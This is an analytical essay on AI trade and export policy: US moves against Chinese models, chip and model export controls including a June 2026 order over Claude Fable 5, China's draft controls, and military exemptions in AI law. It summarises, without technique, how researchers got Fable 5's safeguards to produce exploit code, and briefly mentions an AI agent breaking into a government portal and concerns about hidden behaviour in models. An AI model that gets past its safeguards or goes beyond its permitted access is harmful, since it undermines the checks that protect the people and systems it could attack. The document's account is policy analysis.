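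Other reasons depend on where a model comes from. Chinese developers answer to the Chinese government, and their models might contain hidden behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Companies that build products on these models could also face new licence terms or lose access to later versions. The committees compare this with the case of Huawei, a Chinese telecoms company whose equipment Congress later paid billions to remove. Federal investigators also found that Chinese developers had used fake accounts for distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. These reasons support treating Chinese models differently, though the concerns about dependence and distillation are as much about market share as safety.

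The recommendations begin under the heading "Build the American Alternative". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that on the same day the two committee chairmen asked the president to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources and to have agencies use their products. This pairing resembles the coalitions Yandle described, in which a rule has both moral supporters and commercial beneficiaries. American developers were losing business when the chairmen made their request. *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban* (Zhang, 2026) quotes CNBC figures showing that Chinese models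 took more than 30% of US companies' traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in every week from early February 2026.

The Trump administration has been more cautious than the committees. In July, after the release of the Chinese model Kimi K3, it revived the idea of a ban on Chinese models, citing cybersecurity, while critics warned that a ban would encourage monopolies (Uko, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*). By late August it was still considering a ban despite protests from Nvidia and other technology companies (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). American industry is evidently split, because many companies want cheap models even if OpenAI and Anthropic would welcome a ban.

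The US Department of Homeland Security took the narrower step of ordering civilian agencies to stop buying products from DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, and to remove those already in use. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) adds that the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek's models and that agencies can request exceptions. China's commerce ministry called the order discriminatory and accused Washington of using national security as a pretext. But a government's choice of software for its own offices is fairly weak evidence of protectionism, since Beijing could reasonably be just as cautious about foreign software.

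A plan to make American companies disclose their use of Chinese models would go further. Three people told Reuters that the plan was meant to discourage reliance on Chinese models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing (AsiaOne, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, 2026). Airbnb, for example, would have to announce on its website that it uses Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, even though it runs Chinese models only through US-based providers. John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, says some risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure. Still, the rule would apply to a model because it is Chinese, regardless of its capabilities or who hosts it.

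The charge of a double standard is strongest here. The US government objects to European rules that apply to everyone but cost American companies the most, while it considers rules that single out models for being Chinese. It can point out that China is a military rival, which is a relevant difference. But to be consistent, it would also have to accept a European rule that made companies announce their use of American AI on the ground that Europe shouldn't depend on a foreign power, and it would almost certainly call that rule discriminatory.

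MacCarthy proposes certification instead of a ban. A neutral body would set safety standards covering cyberattacks, bioweapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test every model, American or Chinese, against them. Cloud providers and websites that distribute models would host foreign open-weight models only if the models had passed. An American government that chose certification would give up the commercial benefit of excluding Chinese rivals, which would be some evidence that it was acting for safety reasons.

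### What trade law asks

Trade lawyers have long experience with rules that may be disguised protectionism. The tests under World Trade Organization (WTO) agreements are roughly whether such a rule treats foreign products worse than similar domestic ones, whether it is necessary for a legitimate aim such as health or safety, and whether a measure that restricts trade less would achieve the same aim.

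A dispute over cigarettes shows how the non-discrimination test works. In 2009 the United States banned cigarettes with flavours that might attract young people, including clove, but exempted menthol. Most of the clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, and American companies made nearly all the menthol ones. The WTO's Appellate Body ruled in 2012 that this was discrimination, because menthol attracts young smokers too. It was enough that the exemption didn't fit the purpose of the law, and nobody had to prove what Congress intended.

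Brazil banned imported retreaded tyres because they wear out sooner than new ones and become waste where mosquitoes breed. In 2007, the WTO's Appellate Body accepted that the ban could be necessary to protect public health, since the alternatives would have done less. Brazil still lost because it applied the ban inconsistently, allowing in the same tyres from some of its neighbours.

By these standards, a ban on Chinese models would be hard to justify if its only purpose were to stop dangerous cyber capabilities, because equally capable American models would stay on sale. MacCarthy's certification scheme would be the obvious less restrictive measure. China's filing system would face a similar question about whether regulators need to keep a foreign model off the market when they could require a filter on its answers.

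The tests fail for AI in several ways, and the first is that they may not apply. The strictest tests cover goods, but a model used over the internet is probably a service, and under the WTO's services agreement a country promises equal treatment only in the sectors it has listed. The ordinary trade rules also exclude most government purchasing, so they largely don't cover the DeepSeek order.

Judges would also have to decide which models are alike. Chemists can compare two cigarettes, but two AI models with the same test scores may behave differently in situations that nobody tested. This also makes it harder to find a milder measure than a ban. If the House committees are right that ordinary evaluations can miss hidden behaviour in Chinese models, certification is not an adequate substitute. China could make the same argument about American models, and neither government could refute it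 with existing tests. International standards would normally help a panel decide these questions, but the EU's trouble in producing its own standards suggests that international ones are far off.

The trade agreements also have a broad exception for national security. In a 2019 case between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that judges may check whether a real emergency exists and whether the measure plausibly relates to it. The United States maintains that they may not review such decisions at all. The WTO's Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019 and now has no judges, so a government that loses before a panel can leave the case unresolved by appealing.

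Even a working court would be slow. Indonesia waited more than two years for its ruling on cigarettes, and an AI model would go through several generations in that time. Indonesia could at least read the evidence against its product, whereas the House committees put some of their evidence on Chinese models in a classified annex, so Beijing cannot respond to it.

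## Export controls justified by safety

Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or access to foreign countries or foreign nationals. They apply to a country's own companies, whereas rules accused of protectionism apply to foreign companies that want to sell there. Because export controls usually reduce domestic companies' sales, regulatory protectionism seldom explains them. Governments that restrict AI exports say they are keeping a dangerous technology from those who would misuse it, but other governments suspect them of protecting a technological lead.

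### Chip controls

Developers train advanced models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence from the US Commerce Department to send China any chip above certain performance thresholds. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American technology, such as those Nvidia orders from Taiwan. Further rules restrict exports of chipmaking machines. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, says these rules dragged Japan and the Netherlands into the dispute.

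The US government has had to keep changing the thresholds. Nvidia designed the H20 chip to comply with the rules for China, but in April 2025 the government banned its export too. The H20 is mainly useful for running already trained models.

The Biden administration said in 2022 that it wanted to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons programmes, military planning and surveillance. It also had a competitive motive, which created a conflict of interest, but it was open about this. Weeks before the first rules, national security adviser Jake Sullivan said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips.

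The Cairo Review traces the AI safety argument for chip controls to researchers who saw computing hardware as a practical place to stop anyone from misusing AI, and says the focus narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022. Since then, the same rules have served both AI safety and the effort to constrain China, and outsiders have had trouble working out which matters more to Washington.

The controls seem to have had some effect. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) credits them with helping to keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points to widespread smuggling and to DeepSeek, which built a competitive model anyway by using its hardware more efficiently. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that three years of restrictions pushed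 China to build cheaper and more self-sufficient AI while the gap with the US narrowed. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, though, and nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have done with unrestricted access to chips.

### Selling the restricted chips

In August 2025, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H20 to China again if it paid the US government 15% of the revenue. In December he made a similar offer for the H200, a much more powerful chip, at 25%. The government collects the 25% as a tariff when the chips pass through the United States, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

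Critics replied that a fee doesn't change what a chip can do, so either the H20 was still too dangerous to sell in August or the April ban needed another explanation. Moolenaar, the House select committee's Republican chairman, warned that the arrangement gave the government an incentive to license technology that would improve Chinese AI. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the committee's senior Democrat, said it signaled to China and America's allies that US security principles were negotiable for a fee.

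Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended H20 sales by saying that the chip was only Nvidia's fourth-best and that selling it would keep Chinese developers reliant on American technology. Trump later said that only approved customers could buy the H200 and that Nvidia's newest chips would stay off limits. This policy makes sense as a plan for staying ahead, because Nvidia keeps customers that its Chinese rivals would otherwise win, and American companies keep the best hardware. Beijing apparently took the risk of dependence seriously, since it discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the H200.

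The officials' answers support the safety case much less well, because a developer can train a dangerous model on older chips given enough chips and time. The sales are also awkward for the Netherlands, which gave up business when it restricted its own exports of chipmaking machines under American pressure. It did so for security, and the US government then took a commission on sales that seemed to defeat that purpose. Chatham House calls the policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and says allies can't plan around it.

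### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners that use it to find and fix software flaws. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting such flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Anyone who could fully disable Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had a powerful hacking tool.

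Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June to bar every foreign national from both models. The order covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

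The order came as an "is-informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. The department often sends such letters about chips bound for China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the order's two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation meant to keep American technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

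The law firm Mayer Brown found little precedent for this. The department had never treated an AI model itself as a controlled technology. It had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting a foreigner use software remotely was not an export if no code or technology was transferred. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests legislators thought it had none. No government had used a rule about particular countries' spies to require a licence for every foreigner in the world. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order struck down.

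Anthropic complied but disputed the danger. It said the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. As Anthropic understood it, the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, which other public models would do without any trick. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It said it favoured giving the government power to block unsafe models under a transparent process set out in law.

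The government began to relax the order on 26 June, when Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. It lifted the rest on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Lutnick obtained Anthropic's commitment to look for security risks and fix them, help write standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government.

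Anthropic also tested how much the Amazon technique had revealed. Several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the exploit code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. The government's testers called the safeguards extraordinarily strong, but they were assessing a different question. Anthropic did name the models, so others could repeat the comparison. If the result is right, the order denied foreigners an ability they could get from a Chinese company.

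Officials had grounds for caution on 12 June. They had evidence of a way past the safeguards on an exceptionally capable model, and it took two weeks of joint work to establish how far it went. Aviation regulators sometimes ground a type of aircraft before they know why one crashed, but they ground it for all passengers. This order left Americans free to use Fable 5 until Anthropic shut it down, even though an American criminal with the Amazon technique would have been just as dangerous as a foreign one.

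That exemption for Americans is weaker evidence of the government's motive than it first appears. The Commerce Department was using export law, which covers foreigners, and Just Security suggests that without broader safety legislation the department may have had no better tool than private orders of this kind, so a government concerned only with safety could have written the same letter. The treatment of allies is harder to explain this way. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, yet the order made no exception for it, and a regulation about Chinese and Russian spies gave little reason to bar the British.

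Some Americans suspected a different motive, because the Department of War had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) calls the government hypocritical for not restricting OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In tests by Britain's institute, that model completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in one of ten attempts. But an earlier Mythos model had succeeded more often, so the two companies' products weren't equivalent. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that later in June the government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. This weakens the theory that the government was singling out Anthropic, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

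Lutnick said the government had approved Fable 5 to "strengthen America's leadership in AI", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His announcement did not help foreign readers see the episode as a safety measure. But he was probably addressing Americans, and any commerce secretary would tell them something similar, so the remark is weak evidence of why the department acted.

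### What rival developers offered

Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, released its GLM-5.2 model on 13 June. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the company promised borderless access to a model that any business could download and run on its own machines. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published an open model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Sakana, a Japanese laboratory, advertised its Fugu Ultra model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

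Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. That is plausible for the advertising, and very likely for Sakana's slogan. But a competitive model takes time to train and test, so Z.ai and Rio must have been preparing their releases before Lutnick sent his letter.

The order also can't explain the popularity of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, Chinese open-weight models rose from less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026. AsiaOne notes that lower prices and improving quality had been attracting customers since early 2025. To find an effect of the order, a researcher would have to compare the trend before and after 12 June, preferably among foreign businesses that had been paying for closed American models. Even then, the release of Kimi K3 in July would make the order's effect hard to isolate.

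Foreign customers learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight because of their nationality. The interruption lasted less than three weeks, but a hospital or bank that builds a service on a model has to plan for another. Palantir, an American defence contractor, published a post urging customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Palantir sells software that can run such models, so it had a commercial interest in giving this advice.

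### China's draft controls

China proposed its own AI export controls on 16 October. Two ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the national catalogue of banned and restricted exports, along with 17 in biotechnology and solar power. They invited comments until 15 November and required exporters to register certain transfers in the meantime.

The draft would ban exports of AI that writes and mutates malicious code. It would restrict AI that helps people find software vulnerabilities, an ability that had worried Washington in June. According to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), a large model's core technology would need an export licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train (ten times the figure in the EU's AI Act), has at least two trillion parameters, or ranks among the world's ten most capable.

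China's commerce ministry gave its reasons in a Q&A that CCTV News published as *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). It said criminals or hostile groups could use such tools against power grids and defence systems, and that it wanted AI to remain under human control. It denied targeting any country and pointed out that all major economies have export controls.

The exemptions cover most of what Chinese AI companies sell abroad. Foreigners can keep using restricted models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The controls don't apply to technology that is already public, and companies that want to release more of it openly would get nearly automatic licences. According to Rong, Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max exceed the parameter limit and DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the top ten, but the open versions of all three are exempt. The controls do apply to ERNIE 5.0, a closed Chinese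 model. *China won't stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that within a week of the draft, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had registered to release models openly and license them overseas.

These priorities would be odd if the only purpose were to prevent misuse. A company can watch for attackers on a closed model and cut them off, but it can't do this once it has released the model openly. The ministry has a good reason to leave published technology alone, since a ban would achieve nothing. That reason doesn't apply to unreleased models. Near-automatic licences for those make more sense as support for an industry that wins foreign customers by giving its models away.

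The top-ten criterion also measures competitive standing. A model that can write dangerous code doesn't become harmless when ten better ones appear, though restricting it may then be pointless. The ministry also promised to drop technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced, and to make exports easier for members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Beijing initiated. Justifying that preference on safety grounds would require evidence that members handle the technology more carefully.

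Chinese commentators are fairly open about the economic motive. Rong calls the policy a new stage of "technological sovereignty first" and links it to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China and then moved to Singapore. Manus agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least two billion dollars, but Beijing blocked the sale in April. In Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the trade scholar Cui Fan says the catalogue protects China's economic and technological interests and keeps foreigners from "cherry-picking" its best technology. He also accuses unnamed countries of holding back Chinese research while forcing China to hand over technology.

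China has condemned American controls, so its own draft leaves it open to the charge of a double standard. China could respond that the American chip rules single it out, while its draft names no country. It also published its thresholds and asked for comments, whereas Lutnick's letter was private and took effect immediately. Under the draft, a foreign user of a Chinese chatbot would notice no change. But Beijing has now accepted that a state may withhold advanced AI for its own security, which makes it harder to object to Washington having that power, even if it still criticises how Washington uses it.

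### Distillation and Amodei's proposal

Chinese developers can partly make up for a shortage of chips through distillation, which takes less computing power than developing the same capabilities from scratch. Chip controls therefore increase the incentive to distill. By mid-September 2026, the United States was accusing China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American systems. China replied that Washington wanted to suppress its companies and build a "monopoly of the AI industry" (ABC News, *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation*, 2026). In October, China's commerce ministry said it opposed US sanctions on Chinese companies (Beijing Review, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*, 2026).

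The American complaint is partly commercial, since a rival that copies a model's abilities avoids much of the cost of developing them. Foreigners may have limited sympathy, because American developers trained their own models on vast amounts of other people's writing, often without asking. The complaint is also about safety, because a copy might acquire a dangerous ability without the original's safeguards. The US government could support this claim with tests showing that distilled models answer hazardous requests that the originals refuse, but without such tests the complaint looks mostly like an attempt to protect market share.

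In an essay published on the weekend of 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slowing AI development on safety grounds. He also wanted the United States to slow China's progress, partly by keeping US chip restrictions, and wrote that "global pacing will require cooperation with China". China's foreign ministry responded by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Global Times, a state-run newspaper, said his ideas were "packed with containment provisions targeting China" and called them a Cold War playbook.

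Amodei's two demands are more consistent than the Chinese reaction suggests. A leading country can slow down safely only while its rival is too far behind to overtake it, and limits on the rival's chips prolong that period. Someone who sincerely feared advanced AI might well ask for both. But from Beijing, the proposal looks like a request to stay behind, and it came from the head of a company that competes with Chinese laboratories and bars users in China. Critics can also quote Amodei's 2017 warning that a US–China race could produce "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". The Cairo Review recalls that warning and reports that by 2025 he firmly supported winning the race.

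He was speaking for himself and his company, and Trump was resisting calls for regulation at the time, so the essay is weak evidence of the US government's intentions. The proposal would have been more persuasive in Beijing if he had said when the chip limits would end. If China agreed to slow down and let others verify it, much of the safety reason for the limits would disappear.

### Safety or a lead

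The risks behind the controls are real, and the evidence is strongest for cyberattacks. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used its Claude Code tool against about thirty companies and government bodies. Anthropic estimated that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work, with people stepping in only for a few decisions. The same abilities help defenders. Cody notes that before the June order, Anthropic's partners had used a Mythos model to find more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. Defenders who get such a model several months before attackers can fix many flaws that the attackers would otherwise have used.

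Delay could matter even more for biological weapons, because vaccines and disease surveillance take much longer to prepare than a software patch, but there is less public evidence in this area. The Cairo Review says that some Chinese developers released advanced models without the safeguards against biological and chemical misuse that American companies prioritised. It adds that Anthropic apparently tested two of DeepSeek's models and decided they posed no such risk, but those models date from late 2024 and early 2025.

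Whether a control can gain this time depends partly on what it restricts. Cody concedes that limits on advanced chipmaking machines slowed China, and attributes this to chips being physical goods from a handful of manufacturers, while a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds. That contrast holds for open-weight models, but Fable 5 ran on servers that Anthropic controlled, and the company switched it off in an evening. The June order could stop people from using Fable 5, but not from getting similar help from another model.

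Any export control that delays a rival long enough for defenders to prepare also helps the country imposing it stay ahead, so observers can infer little about the motive from the control's effect on the rival. But a government that cared mainly about safety would make some different choices from one that cared mainly about staying ahead.

A government motivated by safety would get defensive tools to foreign hospitals and power companies early, because attackers who break into one country's systems often use them to reach another's. A government trying to keep its lead would reserve the tools for its own organisations. The American record is mixed so far. The first organisations to regain Mythos 5 in June were American, but Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to international partners. Comparing when allied defenders and American companies of similar importance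 got access would provide useful evidence.

A government that restricts exports for safety should also be willing to publish the level of capability at which it acts and apply that level to every developer. Mayer Brown suggests the Commerce Department could do this by adding a technical definition to its control list. China's draft already includes numerical criteria, but one of them is a ranking. Both governments could state which hazardous tasks a model must be able to perform before they restrict it, and lift the restriction when it no longer keeps that ability from anyone. If U.S. government testers found that a downloadable Chinese model was as capable as a restricted American one, safety would be a poor explanation for keeping the restriction.

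The best evidence of whether the controls are meant for safety would come from the American response to an offered trade. China could offer to let inspectors confirm that its largest developers tested their models for cyber and biological dangers and secured them against theft, in exchange for looser limits on chips. A government that restricted chips to prevent those dangers would have reason to agree, at least partly, while one that wanted to stay ahead would refuse. The United States could also refuse because it feared what the Chinese army would do with the chips, which is neither a pretext nor a concern about AI safety. But it would have to say so, and China would then know that better safety practices alone would not get it the chips. The H200 sales show that the United States will relax a control for money, but no one has tested whether it would do so for verified safety.

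## Military and national-security exemptions in AI rules

The United States might refuse a deal on civilian AI safety partly because it fears what China's army would do with better chips. Yet hardly any of the AI rules that states have adopted apply to armies. Most contain a national-security exemption, a clause that excludes military, defence or intelligence uses from a law or treaty. These clauses are public, unlike concealed programmes, so any foreign ministry can read them, but it then has to work out how much of another country's AI the rules still cover.

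### What the texts leave out

Article 2(3) of the European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies to any type of organisation, including private contractors as well as armies. The article also preserves member states' powers over national security.

The word "exclusively" determines how the exemption applies to systems with more than one purpose. *Recital 24*, an explanatory passage in the European Union's act, covers these cases. A company that markets a system for both military and civilian purposes must make it comply, but an army that buys it can use it without following the act. If an army adapts a civilian system for military use, the act doesn't apply to that use. If somebody uses a military system for policing or disaster relief, even temporarily, the act applies and the user must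 make the system comply.

The AI Act's exemption doesn't require any official to certify that a purpose is military, so in practice companies classify their own products first. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) explains that the European Commission and national authorities oversee the exemption until a case reaches the EU's Court of Justice, and that national approaches could differ significantly. A government may therefore supervise an exemption that its own security services want to use.

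The EU's Court of Justice has tended to read national-security exemptions narrowly. In its 2020 ruling *La Quadrature du Net*, it held that a national-security activity falls outside EU law only when the state carries it out alone, so EU rules can still apply if a government makes private companies take part. The AI Act exempts private companies too, which arguably conflicts with the ruling. The court also tried to distinguish national security from public security, which the act does cover. It described threats to national security as serious and either present or foreseeable, and risks to public security as general and permanent. A company selling software to both a police force and a spy agency can hardly know in advance which kind of threat its customers will face.

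The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organisation separate from the EU, deals with security and defence in different paragraphs of its AI convention. Under Article 3(2), a state doesn't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law and respect its democratic institutions. Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty without conditions.

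Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) calls the national-security paragraph a "blanket exemption". That is a little harsh, since the paragraph keeps human rights law in force. The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), which is not an authoritative interpretation, adds that the convention still covers dual-use systems for purposes unrelated to national security, and ordinary police work unless national security is at stake. But Article 3 doesn't appoint anyone to judge whether national security is at stake, so each government decides for itself, at least initially. "Blanket exemption" is a fairer description of the defence paragraph.

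The UN General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, a US proposal in March and a Chinese one in July. Both apply only to AI in the "non-military domain", but neither defines which dual-use systems count as military or assigns anyone to decide. This gap matters less than it does in Europe, because the resolutions are not binding. In the winter of 2025–26 the Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI, which is also non-binding. Pearson's *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* describes it as a significant political signal.

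### Reasons for leaving armies out

The institutions that wrote the European rules have little authority over armies. The Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. The Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from the Council's work, and the Council's AI convention repeats that wording, so the convention's defence exemption mostly restates an existing limit.

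In *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield*, Csernatoni (2024) finds the case for purely national control increasingly weak. Military AI has effects across borders, and EU states already cooperate on weapons through the European Defence Fund. These are good reasons for governments to agree on common rules, but they didn't give the legislators who wrote the AI Act any power that the EU treaties withhold.

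Secrecy is another reason for these exemptions. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to document how the systems work and how accurate they are, and an enemy who learned when a targeting system fails would try to create those conditions. Recital 24 alludes to this by mentioning the "operational needs" of national security work.

Armies are also bound by the law of armed conflict, which requires them to distinguish combatants from civilians, take precautions, and refrain from attacks that would cause excessive civilian harm. EU legislators considered it a more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This was reasonable, because a product-safety law can't sensibly require weapons to be harmless. States that have joined the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must also review whether a new weapon would be lawful, although they needn't publish the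 result. The United States has not joined. The law of armed conflict has little bearing on peacetime surveillance, and the legislators didn't claim otherwise. They justified the national-security exemption by citing the EU treaties and operational needs.

Critics object that the most dangerous uses of AI escape the rules. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes how a Russian drone guided by experimental AI killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station. The drone steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip and had no link to its operators during the flight. It failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The operators had chosen a type of target but had not selected any particular victim. International criminal law requires intent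 tied to a specific attack, so prosecutors would probably not charge a commander for deaths that nobody foresaw.

Some lawyers argue that whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for what it does and for taking precautions beforehand. Even if they are right, investigators may not be able to determine what a drone detected while it was out of contact. The law of armed conflict also places no duties on the software's developer comparable to those the AI Act places on a company selling software to a hospital.

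Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, worry that weak military standards will spread to civilian life, because military and civilian engineers borrow from each other. They contrast AI with nuclear power, for which the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit on risk of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Governments have not agreed on such a limit for AI, and Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI companies of using a supposed race with China to justify lower standards. Their argument rests on the history of safety engineering, so it can't show how many accidents lower standards have caused. That history also weakens their objection a little, because a military exempt from civilian law can still have strict rules of its own. The US military has long had a safety standard that calls for eliminating hazards where possible.

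European civil society groups fear that governments will stretch "national security" to cover work such as border control. Verfassungsblog notes that member states have no common definition of the term and that the Pegasus spyware scandal set a bad precedent. EU data protection law limits this risk somewhat, because it still applies when a security agency's AI system relies on personal data that private companies collected.

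### One model for a hospital and an army

Suppose a company trains a model that reads medical reports and sensor data and ranks people by urgency. A hospital uses it to decide which emergency patients to treat first, a use the AI Act classes as high-risk, and an army uses it for wounded soldiers. The example is realistic because general-purpose models already have both kinds of customer. Csernatoni recounts that OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies in January 2024.

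| What happens | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells the same version to both | Covers the company and the hospital, but not the army's use | Covers the hospital's use, but not the army's |
| The company makes a separate version only for the army | Does not cover that version | Does not cover that version |
| The army retrains the hospital's version to rank targets | Does not cover the new use | Does not cover the new use |
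| The army lends its own version to a civilian hospital after a flood | Covers the hospital's use | Probably covers the hospital's use |

(If the hospital is private, the convention leaves its government more choice. It can apply the treaty's principles directly or take "other appropriate measures".)

When the hospital and the army buy the same version of the model, the exemption does little harm, because the company has to test the model for the hospital and the army benefits from those tests. But the tests may reveal little about how the model handles blast injuries, and the act doesn't require the army to monitor how the model performs in the field.

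A company could avoid the EU AI Act by making a separate version of its product for military use only. A Verfassungsblog article predicts that suppliers with both military and civilian customers will need at least two versions, but Recital 24 allows a military to use the compliant one. The article also says a separate version would probably not be worth the cost, because the act's requirements are fairly basic. That seems right for triage software, but the cost would matter much less for a large weapons contract.

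The limits that the treaties place on EU powers explain why legislators did not regulate the army's own conduct. They explain less well why legislators exempted a private company's product, because the court has ruled that national security covers only what the state does by itself. The EU could probably have required the company to test its military version before selling it, and let the army decide how to use it.

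The need for secrecy is a better reason to check military AI confidentially than to exempt it from checks. An army that uses a model to assess injuries has a good reason not to publish the injuries the model misjudges, but it could show them to an inspector with a security clearance. The EU AI Act has a similar arrangement for the police, who register certain high-risk systems in a non-public part of the EU database.

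The objection to the military exemption is strongest when an army retrains a model to choose targets. The model's mistakes can then kill civilians, yet the AI Act no longer requires anyone to manage the risk or report an accident. The law of armed conflict applies to each strike, but it has no equivalent of the act's detailed duties on testing and record-keeping. Still, this may not be the most dangerous use. The act does cover hospitals, and a flaw in a model used by thousands of them could kill more people than one in a model used by a single brigade.

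Other governments also can't tell from the outside which version is running. An AI agent built only for a defence ministry could break into a foreign government's portal, as an OpenAI agent did in Australia, and the AI Act would not require the ministry or its supplier to report it. The foreign government could still complain under general international law if it found out who was responsible. So even if a country complied perfectly with civilian AI rules, a rival would learn little about what that country's army does with the same technology.

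### What states accept in military forums

If armies need their own AI rules, governments could write them in forums that deal with military matters, though these have had modest results so far. In February 2026, governments met in La Coruña, Spain, for the third summit on responsible AI in the military domain (REAIM). They considered a non-binding declaration calling for human oversight, risk assessments, testing and transparency about how armies use AI to make decisions. Fewer than half of the attending states signed it, as Hayadan reports, and neither the United States nor China did.

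The American refusal was a change of direction. In 2023, on the last day of the first REAIM summit, the Biden administration launched its own political declaration on responsible military AI. Pearson says the Biden administration led the early international discussion, which the Trump administration then "torpedoed". Declining to sign a second voluntary text gives other governments less reason to expect that the 2023 declaration still guides American policy, though it doesn't break a promise made in that declaration.

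The refusals in Spain are conflicts of interest rather than double standards, since neither government was asking other armies to accept the declaration. Even so, according to Hayadan, the absence of the two leading AI powers made other countries more hesitant. A middle-sized country that restrains its army gains little if neither power does the same.

Talks on autonomous weapons have gone further. They take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 member states. An expert group spent three years on possible elements of an agreement and adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to its chair. At their conference on 21 November, the member states told the group to develop an international instrument in 2027 and 2028. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that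 they won't decide whether the instrument will be legally binding until it has been drafted.

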